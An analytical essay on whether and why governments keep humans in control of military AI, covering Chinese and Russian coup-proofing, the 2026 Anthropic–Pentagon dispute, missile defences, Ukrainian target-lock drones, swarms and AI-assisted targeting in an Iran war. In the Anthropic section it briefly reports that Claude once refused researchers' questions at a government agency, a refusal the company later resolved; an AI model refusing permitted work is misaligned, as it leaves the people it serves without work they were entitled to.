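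A leader may distrust his officers because he fears they will fight badly or because he fears they will disobey him. The Foreign Affairs article is mostly about the first fear, which applies in some form to every army with inexperienced officers. Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies raises the second in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2025). She writes that if corruption at the top persists, PLA leaders could seek AI-enabled command as a way to overcome potential disloyalty, though she says such systems are still a long way off.

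Lim gives two reasons to doubt that machines can fill the gap. First, the army's own newspaper, PLA Daily, has kept insisting on the commander's final authority. Second, planning and readiness software learns from what units report, and a purge encourages officers to report good news.

More data would not solve this. Suppose 100 brigades each rate their readiness for war on a 100-point scale. Honest reports might each be off by about 10 points in either direction, and averaging 100 of them would cut the typical error to about 1 point (10 ÷ √100). Now suppose every commander has watched a colleague disappear and adds 20 points to be safe. Averaging still cancels the honest mistakes, but the result is 20 points too high, so the software gives Xi a wrong answer that looks precise.

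Lim applies the argument only to systems that depend on human reporting. A program that finds submarines from sonar recordings doesn't use readiness reports, so frightened officers do little to distort its results. The most exposed systems are those meant to assess what a leader's own army can do, and a leader who distrusts his officers wants help most with that assessment.

China's leadership knows that units falsify reports. According to Lim, the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 that warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". PLA Daily has also published concerns about bad data. Lim found some 340 articles connecting AI with data quality and related topics, and the yearly count rose from 9 in 2018 to 77 in 2025. But he found none in his whole collection that connected the fear caused by purges to the data that military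 AI would use.

He acknowledges that the newspaper may be unable to print this because doing so would mean blaming Xi's own campaign. His keyword search could also miss a hint, such as an article about an American unit that inflated its scores.

Lim may also underrate what AI could do for a suspicious leader. Engine hours, fuel use and radio traffic are harder to fake than a written report, and software could compare them with what a brigade claims. A leader might want such a system to watch his officers, whether or not he wanted to replace them. It would strengthen his political control while leaving the decision to fire with people.

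CEPA's *China Bets Big on Military AI* says that the PLA's centralised decision-making may keep it from making good use of decision-support systems. A brigade commander who has to wait for permission gains little from fast advice. Centralisation could also make autonomous weapons more attractive, since leaders who will not let junior officers improvise may prefer a drone that follows fixed instructions when the radio link fails. Talmadge's findings about coup-proofed armies make this plausible. It is perhaps the best reason to expect an autocracy to loosen human control at the front while tightening it at the top, but there is little direct evidence that Chinese leaders think this way.

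### Russia: thin evidence

Most of what outsiders know about political control in Russia concerns people. The state uses ordinary coup-proofing measures. In 2016, Putin created a National Guard that answers to him and put his former chief bodyguard, Viktor Zolotov, in charge. The security service, the FSB, has its own officers inside the armed forces to watch for disloyalty, and in 2018 the defence ministry brought back a directorate for political work among the troops.

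They did not prevent the mutiny of June 2023. Wagner, a mercenary army that Yevgeny Prigozhin ran with state money, seized the headquarters of Russia's southern military district in Rostov and sent a column towards Moscow. Hardly any regular units joined, but few tried to stop the column on the ground. Prigozhin called off the march within a day and died in a plane crash two months later.

The mutiny can support arguments both for and against relying on machines. Robots would not have followed Prigozhin out of anger at the defence ministry. But he was dangerous because he had his own armed force outside the regular chain of command, and a contractor who controlled access to a fleet of robots would have the same advantage. There is little or no public evidence that the Kremlin has drawn either conclusion about AI.

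Russia's official texts don't show whether personal rule changes its reasons for keeping human control over military AI. A personal ruler would want the strict control from the top that Russia described to the NPT conference, but most nuclear powers could write much the same. Akhromeyev's reported rejection of an automatic version of Perimeter is more revealing, but he served a party that ruled through a collective leadership, so his choice is weak evidence of what Putin would choose. Claims about how personal rule affects Russian military AI are therefore mostly deduced from what such rulers generally fear.

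### Legislatures and voters

In elected governments, people outside the army and the executive can object. The American Congress has mostly used this power to ask for information. Its defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, and the act for 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Neither act requires a human in the loop. If the Pentagon dropped the directive's standard of human judgment, Congress would find out but would have to pass a law to restore it.

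Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the directive, thinks other rules matter more. He told Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that the law on the use of force and the Pentagon's guidance on it keep people involved in battlefield decisions, and that these rules apply to a bow and arrow as much as to a drone. Schneider asked what such rules are worth if a defence secretary ignores them. Horowitz replied that this would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, rather than an argument about autonomous weapons in particular. That is logically fair, but it means the law restrains a government only if somebody can enforce it. China and Russia have accepted much of the same law of war, but they have no court or parliament that can overrule the leadership.

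Horowitz is more worried about senior leaders than about drone crews, because training and standard procedures reach soldiers but not necessarily their leaders. An elected president can trust a program that produces the answers he wants as easily as a dictator can, although more people around him can safely tell him that his trust is misplaced.

Voters could be another restraint if they cared enough. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey of 9,000 people by the polling company Ipsos in January 2026, with 1,000 respondents each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses varied in whether they involved lethal force and in how much they left to the machine. The mildest was analysing satellite images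 to find enemy supply routes, and the most extreme was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

The fully autonomous lethal system got the least support in all nine, including China. Most publics still leaned slightly towards accepting it, perhaps because the question described a defensive system. Britain's average, 3.89, was the only one below the midpoint of the scale. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4, and only 4 fits the result for Britain.)

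Jungherr and colleagues then looked at which attitudes went with support. The figures below measure the strength of each association, and a negative figure means that people with that attitude were less supportive:

| Attitude | Support for all six uses | Support for the fully autonomous lethal system |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| AI is dangerous for society | 0.13 | 0.19 |
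| Machines deciding on life and death is wrong in principle | −0.02 | −0.17 |

Principled objections to killer robots hardly affected people's opinions of military AI in general. They did affect opinions of the fully autonomous system, but a good opinion of AI had about four times as much effect. Surprisingly, people who thought AI dangerous were slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may expect rival states to use it and want their own army to keep up, though they can't confirm this from the survey.

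These answers put little pressure on an elected government to do more than keep a person formally involved. A government could hand most of the work of choosing targets to decision-support software, leave an officer to press the button, and offend few voters. The survey also does not measure whether any government listens to such opinions.

The results also give little evidence that democratic publics are unusually attached to human control. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support. The gap between lethal and non-lethal uses was smaller in China than in Europe, but it was also smaller in Taiwan, which is a democracy. The survey did not include Russia. Chinese respondents may have been careful when a stranger asked about the army, which makes their approval harder to interpret. But caution is unlikely to explain why they too liked the fully autonomous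 weapon least.

### Suppliers: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Private companies develop much of the best AI, and in an elected system they can publicly refuse to work with the government. Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* that a government gets the most out of a company's expertise by leaving it alone, but then the company may build the wrong thing or refuse the work. Strict rules and penalties give the government more control but make the company less useful. Johansen and Kruck expect all advanced democratic military powers to face some version of this choice, and they think strong competition with a rival pushes governments towards control.

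In 2026, the Pentagon put its control over military AI ahead of its work with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had signed a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

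Anthropic's stated objection to using AI in fully autonomous weapons was operational risk. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, quote its view that today's frontier models are not "reliable enough" for such weapons and that using them this way would endanger civilians and American troops. A Chinese general could make the same argument about a Chinese model. Anthropic's objection to domestic surveillance appealed instead to Americans' fundamental rights.

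On 27 February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March, relying on two laws. By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August, a federal judge in California rejected the designation made under one of the laws, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

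The two rulings are less contradictory than they look because the two laws set different standards. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the appeals court did not dispute that the first law requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none, but held that the second requires only a reasonable concern. The government had evidence that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at an agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The government feared that a refusal during an operation could cost lives. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government also dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after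 delivery, but the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian summary of the dispute. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its decision before finding reasons for it, and that no company would build in safeguards if any safeguard the department disliked could bring a designation. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the administration asked the full court on 18 November to deny the request. The court had not decided by 20 November, and the designation remained in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*,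 expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Horowitz's account suggests that the government was not trying to abandon human control in its dispute with Anthropic. He thinks the company was right about the limits of language models, but he doubts that the Pentagon was asking for autonomous weapons that run on them. He says Anthropic was worried about a possible future request, and that such a weapon would be unlikely to pass the Pentagon's own review.

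In court, the government defended its own control over a supplier. Like the president with the robots, it worried that whoever builds and updates the software can withhold or change it. The worry has some basis, since in 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to occupied Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. A commander whose weapons depend on a company's consent lacks part of the control that officers want, even if the company is right.

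Suppliers are a modest restraint. Anthropic's refusal kept its models out of a use that the Pentagon may not have been planning, and the Pentagon found eight other suppliers within about two months. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, and other companies will remember that when they negotiate. Chinese companies are much less able to refuse publicly, although their engineers can work slowly or badly on a project they dislike.

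### What a difference between systems can explain

No election, court or supplier could force the leaders of China or Russia to keep people in control of weapons, yet both governments say people must stay in control. Constraints that exist only in democracies therefore can't explain their position.

The United States could still have its own reasons for the same policy. Perhaps American leaders favour human control because they fear Congress and the courts, while Chinese leaders favour it because they fear their generals. If Congress and the courts were the main American reason, the Pentagon should loosen human control once they stop checking it. If the main reason is that weapons fail and wars can start by accident, the Pentagon should keep much of that control even then, because it would still lose the aircraft or have to fight the war. The 2026 order to adopt AI faster is not a clean test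 of which reason matters more, because competition with China changed over the same period.

Operational and strategic risk do not have this problem, because they exist under any political system. Political control exists everywhere too, but governments fear different people and so want control in different hands. The table below gives what one would expect from each type of government. These are predictions, and the evidence for the last row is the weakest:

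| | Whom the government most needs to restrain | Who it will want in control |
|---|---|---|
| Elected government | Officers and officials who exceed the law | The commander, with civilian officials able to review the decision |
| Party rule | Officers who put the army above the party | The commander together with the party's representatives |
| Personal rule | Anyone who could command a force of his own | The ruler and a few people he trusts |

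The political system may therefore explain who holds control better than it explains whether humans keep it. Even its link to who holds control is loose. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, while a Chinese brigade commander normally has to take a major decision to his party committee.

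## When militaries loosen human control: speed, jamming and numbers

Militaries with good reasons to keep people in control still let machines act by themselves in some situations. Ships' crews do this when missiles are coming in, and drone pilots do it when jamming cuts off their video. If governments mean what they say about human control, they should give it up only where keeping it would do them more harm than losing it would.

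### A rule for delegating

Human delay costs lives when it lets an attack through, and machine error costs lives when a weapon fires at the wrong thing. A government that cares about both should delegate when the expected loss from delay exceeds the expected loss from added machine error:

d × L > (m − s) × W

Here d is the chance that waiting for a person lets an attack through, and L is the loss if that happens. m is the chance of a wrong attack if the machine acts alone, s is the chance of one if a person supervises it, and W is the harm a wrong attack does.

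Take a warship with a gun that can shoot down missiles by itself. A missile that gets through kills 200 sailors, and a wrong attack, for example on an airliner, kills 150 people. On automatic, the chance of a wrong attack is 1%. Supervision cuts it to 0.2% but slows the gun down, so when the ship is under fire there is a 30% chance that a missile gets through. On a quiet patrol, where an attack is very unlikely, that chance is 0.01%. If the automatic gun never misses a missile, the expected deaths are:

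| | From wrong attacks | From delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under fire, automatic | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Under fire, supervised | 0.3 | 60 | 60.3 |
| Quiet patrol, automatic | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Quiet patrol, supervised | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

A crew should set its gun to automatic under fire and take it off automatic on a quiet patrol. The two settings are equally good when the delay from human control has a 0.6% chance of letting a missile through. If that delay would make the defence fail in 30% of real attacks, the captain should switch to automatic once he thinks there is a 2% chance of an attack, long before he expects one.

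A large enough W reverses the result, so strategic risk can outweigh even a serious threat to the ship. If delay has a 30% chance of letting a missile through, the captain should still keep the gun supervised when a wrong attack would cause more than 7,500 expected deaths. A wrong attack with a 1% chance of starting a war that kills a million people would cause 10,000 expected deaths.

The rule leaves open whose deaths count, so a government that gives little weight to foreign civilians will set W low and delegate sooner while still following the rule.

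### Missile defences on automatic

The American Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects ships at close range. In automatic mode, it finds, tracks and fires at anything whose speed and course match those of an incoming missile. The crew decides when to switch it on, then watches and can order it to hold fire, so the crew is on the loop.

That supervision may last only a few seconds. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx against a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers that distance in five or six seconds. The gun can also fire at the wrong target. In February 1991, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx on automatic when the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, strips of metal meant to confuse an Iraqi missile. The Jarrett's gun fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri with four rounds.

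Bode, Huelss and colleagues argue in *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons* (2023) that decades of automated air defence have made the operator's job both smaller and more complicated. They take three conditions for meaningful control from research on human factors. Operators must understand how the system picks targets, know enough about the situation around them, and be able to question the system's output. In their view, air-defence operators usually can't meet these conditions.

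No crew could question anything in five seconds, so a strict version of the test would forbid a defence that nearly every navy considers essential. But Bode and colleagues are more concerned about how governments use the precedent. American delegates in Geneva have cited Phalanx and the Aegis system as models of appropriate interaction between people and machines. A few seconds of supervision may be the best anyone can do against a missile, but that does not make it adequate for a weapon that has an hour to search for trucks.

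### The Harpy and its successor

Militaries delegate more to the Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting munition described earlier, than to a ship's gun. A person chooses only the search area and the moment of launch, so the attack itself is out of the loop. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, calls the Harpy "basically an autonomous system", though one whose sensors cannot target people directly. Its attack can still kill the soldiers operating the radar.

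Armies have accepted weapons that attack radars without human approval because waiting for approval often means losing the target, and because wrong attacks are fairly rare. A radar crew that fears attack may transmit for only a minute or two and then move. Military radars also have a distinctive signal, and civilians rarely own one.

Its Israeli maker later developed the Harop, which carries a camera and can attack almost anything the camera sees. An operator can pick the target and break off the attack over a video link. The wider range of possible targets raised the chance of hitting the wrong one, and the designers restored human control. Armies that wanted as much autonomy as the technology allowed would have had no reason to pay for the link.

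### Drones that finish an attack after jamming

In Ukraine, jamming is the main pressure on human control. A pilot steers a drone by video from several kilometres away, and often loses the signal just before impact. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons from the front for a Ukrainian regiment, described the common answer, called target lock, to Business Insider. According to HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, which summarises the interview, an attack works as follows:

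1. The operator finds a target on the screen and marks it for the guidance software.
2. The software follows the marked object and corrects the drone's course.
3. If jamming cuts the video or the command link, the drone carries on to the same object.

Drones can also lose their links without enemy interference. The Hornet, a strike drone with target lock, communicates through a Starlink terminal, and a steep dive can turn its antenna away from the satellite.

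By the definitions used here, this attack has a human in the loop, because a person approved the target. Nobody can stop it after the link drops, just as nobody can stop an artillery shell after it is fired, but the loss of control lasts only seconds. If the chance that a commander would want to change an order is 2% per hour, as assumed earlier, the chance of this happening during ten seconds without contact is about 1 in 18,000, compared with 15% for a munition that circles for eight hours.

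Some Ukrainian drones may do more than this. Ukraine said in an interview that drones in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 attack on Russian airbases, used AI to continue along planned routes after losing their signal, and that their warheads armed themselves on detecting a target. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль*, a Ukrainian news agency's summary of that interview, repeats this as Ukraine's account, along with Ukraine's claim to have hit 41 aircraft. One of the experts interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* sees AI selecting and recognising targets in nearly all the published videos of long-range strikes on Russian supply lines. Zhluktenko says instead that every system now in use has a person substantially in the loop. They may be talking about different drones, or may disagree about what counts as selecting a target.

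Ukraine has strong reasons to give its drones more autonomy, since it has fewer soldiers than Russia and wants each operator to handle more drones. Yet its operators mostly still choose the targets. One practical reason, according to another comment in the UNN article, is that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself may build up errors and threaten Ukraine's own troops or civilians. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, an article in a Norwegian engineering magazine, also judges that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. Operational risk seems to limit delegation even in a war for survival, although the limit may last only as long as the software is unreliable.

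Jamming also doesn't always force an army to delegate. Since 2024, both sides have flown drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't affect, so the pilot sees the target until impact. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag on trees. Both armies use these drones alongside ones with target lock.

### The Lancet and the Kargu-2

The Lancet is Russia's best-known loitering munition. Its maker, ZALA, has advertised that the Lancet can find and hit targets by itself. Published videos usually show an operator steering it by camera, often with a second drone watching. Some since 2023 also show an on-screen frame that stays on the target during the dive, which looks much like Ukraine's target lock. A video can't show whether software also chose the target, and the Russian army has reason to publish its successes.

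Other Russian claims deserve the same caution. In 2022, a Russian defence official claimed that almost all of the country's high-precision weapons contained AI, but Bode and colleagues report that observers described the use of AI in the first year of the invasion as minimal.

Makers sometimes deny that their weapons act autonomously. In March 2021, a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 munitions had been used in Libya to "hunt down" retreating fighters without direct human control. The head of the company that makes them said the Kargu-2 can't select a target and attack unless an operator presses a button. He may be right, but a company that might boast of autonomy at an arms fair has good reason to deny it after a UN report. No outsider has been able to establish which account is true.

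### Swarms and the shortage of operators

Large numbers of drones make human control harder to keep even without jamming or urgency. Hive Security's *Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an unsigned blog post that relays Chinese state-media demonstrations, describes a system called Atlas that lets one operator control 96 drones. If each drone finds a possible target every ten minutes, the operator has about six seconds to judge each one. An operator who needs thirty seconds can handle only twenty drones.

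A military that wanted thirty-second checks could assign five operators to the swarm. The PLA has about two million members, so a lack of people is hardly the obstacle. Maintaining 96 video links is harder, because they need a lot of radio capacity and an enemy will try to jam them. An army that assigns one person to 96 drones is therefore partly choosing to allow only six seconds for each check.

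Chinese military writers find large numbers attractive. McCauley's *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* summarises a March 2026 PLA Daily article on "winning by quantity" in swarm operations. The article is part of a discussion about moving from expensive high-performance systems to cheap mass-produced ones. Cheap drones will probably have worse sensors and weaker radios, so they would make more errors and be harder to supervise.

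The PLA's wartime capabilities are much less certain. Defense One (2025) described Chinese analysts' claims that AI-driven mechanised brigades were ahead of American ones in battlefield digitisation, and a smaller company's "decision-making brain" for planning operations. The people making such claims want to sell a product or impress a rival. In 2020, Kania's *"AI weapons" in Chinese military innovation* found no direct evidence that the PLA had fielded a weapon that fully met its own dictionary's definition of an "AI weapon", one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. Chinese technology has advanced a long way since then, but China hasn't fought a war since 1979, so its swarms are untested in combat.

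### Target lists in the Iran war

An officer who has almost no time to check a target has delegated most of the decision to the decision-support system, even though the officer formally still makes it.

The best-known evidence of officers approving targets in seconds comes from Gaza. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, Israeli software that marked people as suspected militants. One intelligence officer told Abraham that he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. The software was reportedly wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli army replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. The report relies on unnamed officers, but several of them gave similar accounts.

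The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was faster still overall. The forces involved struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). American staff used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other intelligence into lists of possible targets. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* adds that Maven also ranked targets, recommended weapons and assessed the legal grounds for a strike. It cites a Georgetown University study in which an artillery unit of about 20 people could use Maven to do work that had once taken about 2,000.

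These figures don't show that officers approved targets in seconds. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but if ten teams shared the work evenly, each had more than 14 minutes per target. The number of teams is not public, and staff had reviewed many of the targets before the war. Talk of "seconds" comes mainly from academics and from Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp. Academics use "decision compression" to describe planning that shrinks from weeks to minutes or seconds, but the term doesn't measure how long anyone looked at a target. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) quotes Karp's view that a system like the one his company sells makes an enemy obsolete by cutting the time from detection to destruction from hours to seconds.

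On the first day, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab. Iranian state media said it had killed at least 168 children, according to Lyngaas (2026) in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Critics suspected that the software was at fault. Livingstone (2026) asked in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* whether a person had verified the target.

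Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports a different explanation from former officers and people familiar with the campaign. The school stood in a Revolutionary Guard compound that was probably on a target list American staff had built over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public sources mentioned the school, but nobody had updated the compound's entry. People normally review such targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they did so here, they probably relied on outdated information. His sources think AI could have caught the error because it is good at comparing images and searching public records.

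If they are right, the school is evidence against haste and against trusting human review, but it does not show a machine choosing the wrong target. A compound that has been on a list for years is not going to move, so delay loses almost nothing and under the rule staff should check it. Spending fifteen more minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 20 people about twelve and a half hours, and they could have done it before the war. Missile launchers that are about to move leave less time for checking, and Albergotti says AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets like those. The danger is that staff will apply the pace that suits launchers to every target.

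Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Former officials also told O'Connor that the systems mostly did what their designers intended, but that the people behind them may not have been able to keep up. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September also warned that people may not keep up with the systems (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

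*Maven's dawn*, an analysis by Shabibi (2026) for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's first uses in Somalia reduced harm to civilians, although supporters of such software say it can make strikes more accurate. Harm to civilians increased, but the software may not be the cause, because Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, around the time Maven began.

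### Mission or political system?

The cases differ in what the person does and in how well outsiders know it:

| Task | What the person does | Who does it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting down missiles | Sets the mode, watches, can stop the weapon | All three powers and many others | Well documented |
| Hunting radars with a Harpy | Chooses the area and the launch time | Israel built it, China bought it | Good on the design, thinner on combat use |
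| Finishing a drone attack | Picks the target | Ukraine and Russia | Interviews and videos |
| Attacking with a swarm | Gives the group a task | China and the United States are developing it | Mostly demonstrations and makers' claims |
| Working through long target lists | Approves each target | The United States and Israel | Good on the number of strikes, poor on the time per approval |

Every type of government appears in the table, and the person's role varies with the task. Boulanin and Verbruggen's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), written for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, was the first broad survey of the field. It found automatic air defences in at least 89 countries, far more than have any one political system. UNA-UK (2018), a British charity that supports the United Nations, gives the survey's totals as at least 381 military systems with some autonomy,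 175 of them weapons and most of those remotely controlled drones. The survey predates nearly all the developments in Ukraine, but it shows that automatic missile defence was widespread before AI became fashionable.

Bode and colleagues compared the United States, China and Russia more closely. They found that the three took different diplomatic positions but that their weapons development was broadly similar. All three governments want weapons that need less human involvement, and each cites the others as a reason. The comparison stops in early 2023 and relies on public documents, so it is better evidence of what the three were building and saying than of how their crews behave.

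Ukraine and Russia are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. Ukraine has an elected government, though martial law has delayed its elections, and Russia has a personal ruler. They are fighting on the same front, under similar jamming, with similar drones. Both have adopted target lock, and both use fibre-optic cable to keep the pilot connected. If the political system strongly affected how much control armies give up, the two countries' choices would probably differ more clearly.

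Political systems may still have some effect. Ukraine and Russia inherited the same Soviet military tradition and copy each other's equipment within months. China might behave differently from both in its first modern war. In 2020, Kania found no known Chinese parallel to the US Directive 3000.09, and in early 2023, Bode and colleagues found no published Chinese national measures against autonomous weapons, so outsiders can't tell what rules a Chinese crew would follow.

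Political systems affect what the public learns. Americans know about the school in Minab because journalists had sources and members of Congress asked questions. The evidence about China comes largely from trade shows and an official newspaper. Simply comparing the known cases will therefore make elected governments look more reckless, relative to China, than they are.

### PLA writing on the move to "on the loop"

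*The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022), from CNA, a research organisation that works mainly for the US Navy, summarises an article on future command systems in the PLA's newspaper, PLA Daily. The article argues that advancing technology will lead militaries to keep people on the loop, supervising autonomous weapons, and treats human approval of each action as an intermediate stage. The same issue of the report covers a more cautious article, in which a PLA Navy researcher expects people to remain integral to unmanned operations, from development through planning to execution.

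The newspaper has since also run an article with the opposite emphasis. Published on New Year's Eve 2024, it said that AI must remain a "tool guided by human judgment", according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Lim found many similar assertions.

These positions conflict less than they seem. A commander can keep final authority over a plan while his drones pick individual targets under supervision, and a PLA writer could describe that as human command. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, found many "shades of grey" in China's understanding of the relationship between people and machines. The 2022 article is one author's forecast, not doctrine, but it shows that a Chinese officer could expect people to stop approving each shot and still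 think they were in command, much as American officers can under their directive.

### Is human control only a phrase?

A sceptic could say that a principle which permits the Phalanx, the Harpy, 96 drones per operator and a 20-second check permits anything. The three governments' texts are loose enough to allow all four. Defense Secretary Hegseth told the Senate that "AI is not making lethal decisions", which is formally true however little time an officer has to decide. Lyngaas adds that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the process they can use AI.

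One reply is that control has moved to an earlier stage. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) distinguishes control by design, which comes from testing and trust in the system, from direct control by someone who can stop an attack. The Hoover essay argues that people have the most control over a weapon during political decisions and early research, and the least when it is in use. It compares this with aviation, where investigators trace a crash back to whoever trained the pilot or built the faulty part. Such tracing helps to assign responsibility but does much less for control, because an investigation starts after the damage is done and no engineer could have given the munition in the valley information about secret talks that began after launch.

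A better reply is that armies go to some trouble to keep human control where it is useful to them. They developed the Harop's video link, they put up with fragile cables, and they have people choose targets for drones that might be able to choose their own. They would be unlikely to do this if human control were only a phrase. But self-interest alone can explain all of it, so the sceptic still has a serious point. If better software cut the warship's chance of a wrong attack from 1% to 0.3%, the break-even chance that delay lets a missile through, above which automatic fire is the better choice, would fall from 0.6% to 0.075%. The captain would then leave the gun on automatic on many more days, without any change in his government's policy.

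The change may also be hard to notice. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how growing autonomy erodes human decision-making as AI moves from analysing information to directing what happens next. The officer keeps the same title and the same button throughout, so whether a state has kept control depends on details that governments rarely publish, such as how long its officers look at a target, how often they reject one, and whether they can call a weapon back.

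### Does one side's delegation force the other's?

Many strategists think that no state can safely keep people in control if its rival doesn't. Under the rule, this is true when the rival's autonomous weapons push the risk from delay above the break-even point. Suppose a rival buys fast autonomous drones, and the chance that delay lets an attack through on an ordinary patrol rises from 0.01% to 1%. The break-even point is 0.6%, so the warship's captain should now leave the gun on automatic.

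But the rival's machines also make the captain's mistakes deadlier. If a wrong shot now sets off automatic return fire and kills 1,500 people instead of 150, the break-even point rises to 6%, and he should keep the gun supervised after all. When one side delegates, it gives the other a reason to delegate and a reason to keep human control, and the result depends on which is stronger.

The claim that militaries must loosen human control is strongest for defence against fast attacks. A navy that automates its guns against a swarm can still have people approve its attacks on ships. Most delegation to machines so far has also had causes other than rivals' autonomous weapons. Militaries adopted Phalanx to counter fast missiles and target lock to counter jamming.

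The United States and China can still start an arms race because each believes it is in one, even without proof that the other has handed decisions to machines. Kania describes Chinese fears of falling behind the American military, and warns that in trying to catch up the PLA could rush out unsafe or untested weapons. Bode and colleagues trace American investment to a strategy announced in 2014 in response to Chinese and Russian modernisation, while many Chinese analysts saw the United States as ahead.

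The Iran war should weaken that belief, since striking 13,000 targets in a month didn't bring victory over a much weaker opponent. But it can't show what the same speed would do in a war between equals. A Chinese planner who reads about strikes on 1,000 targets in a day may well decide that the PLA must match that pace, whatever happened afterward.
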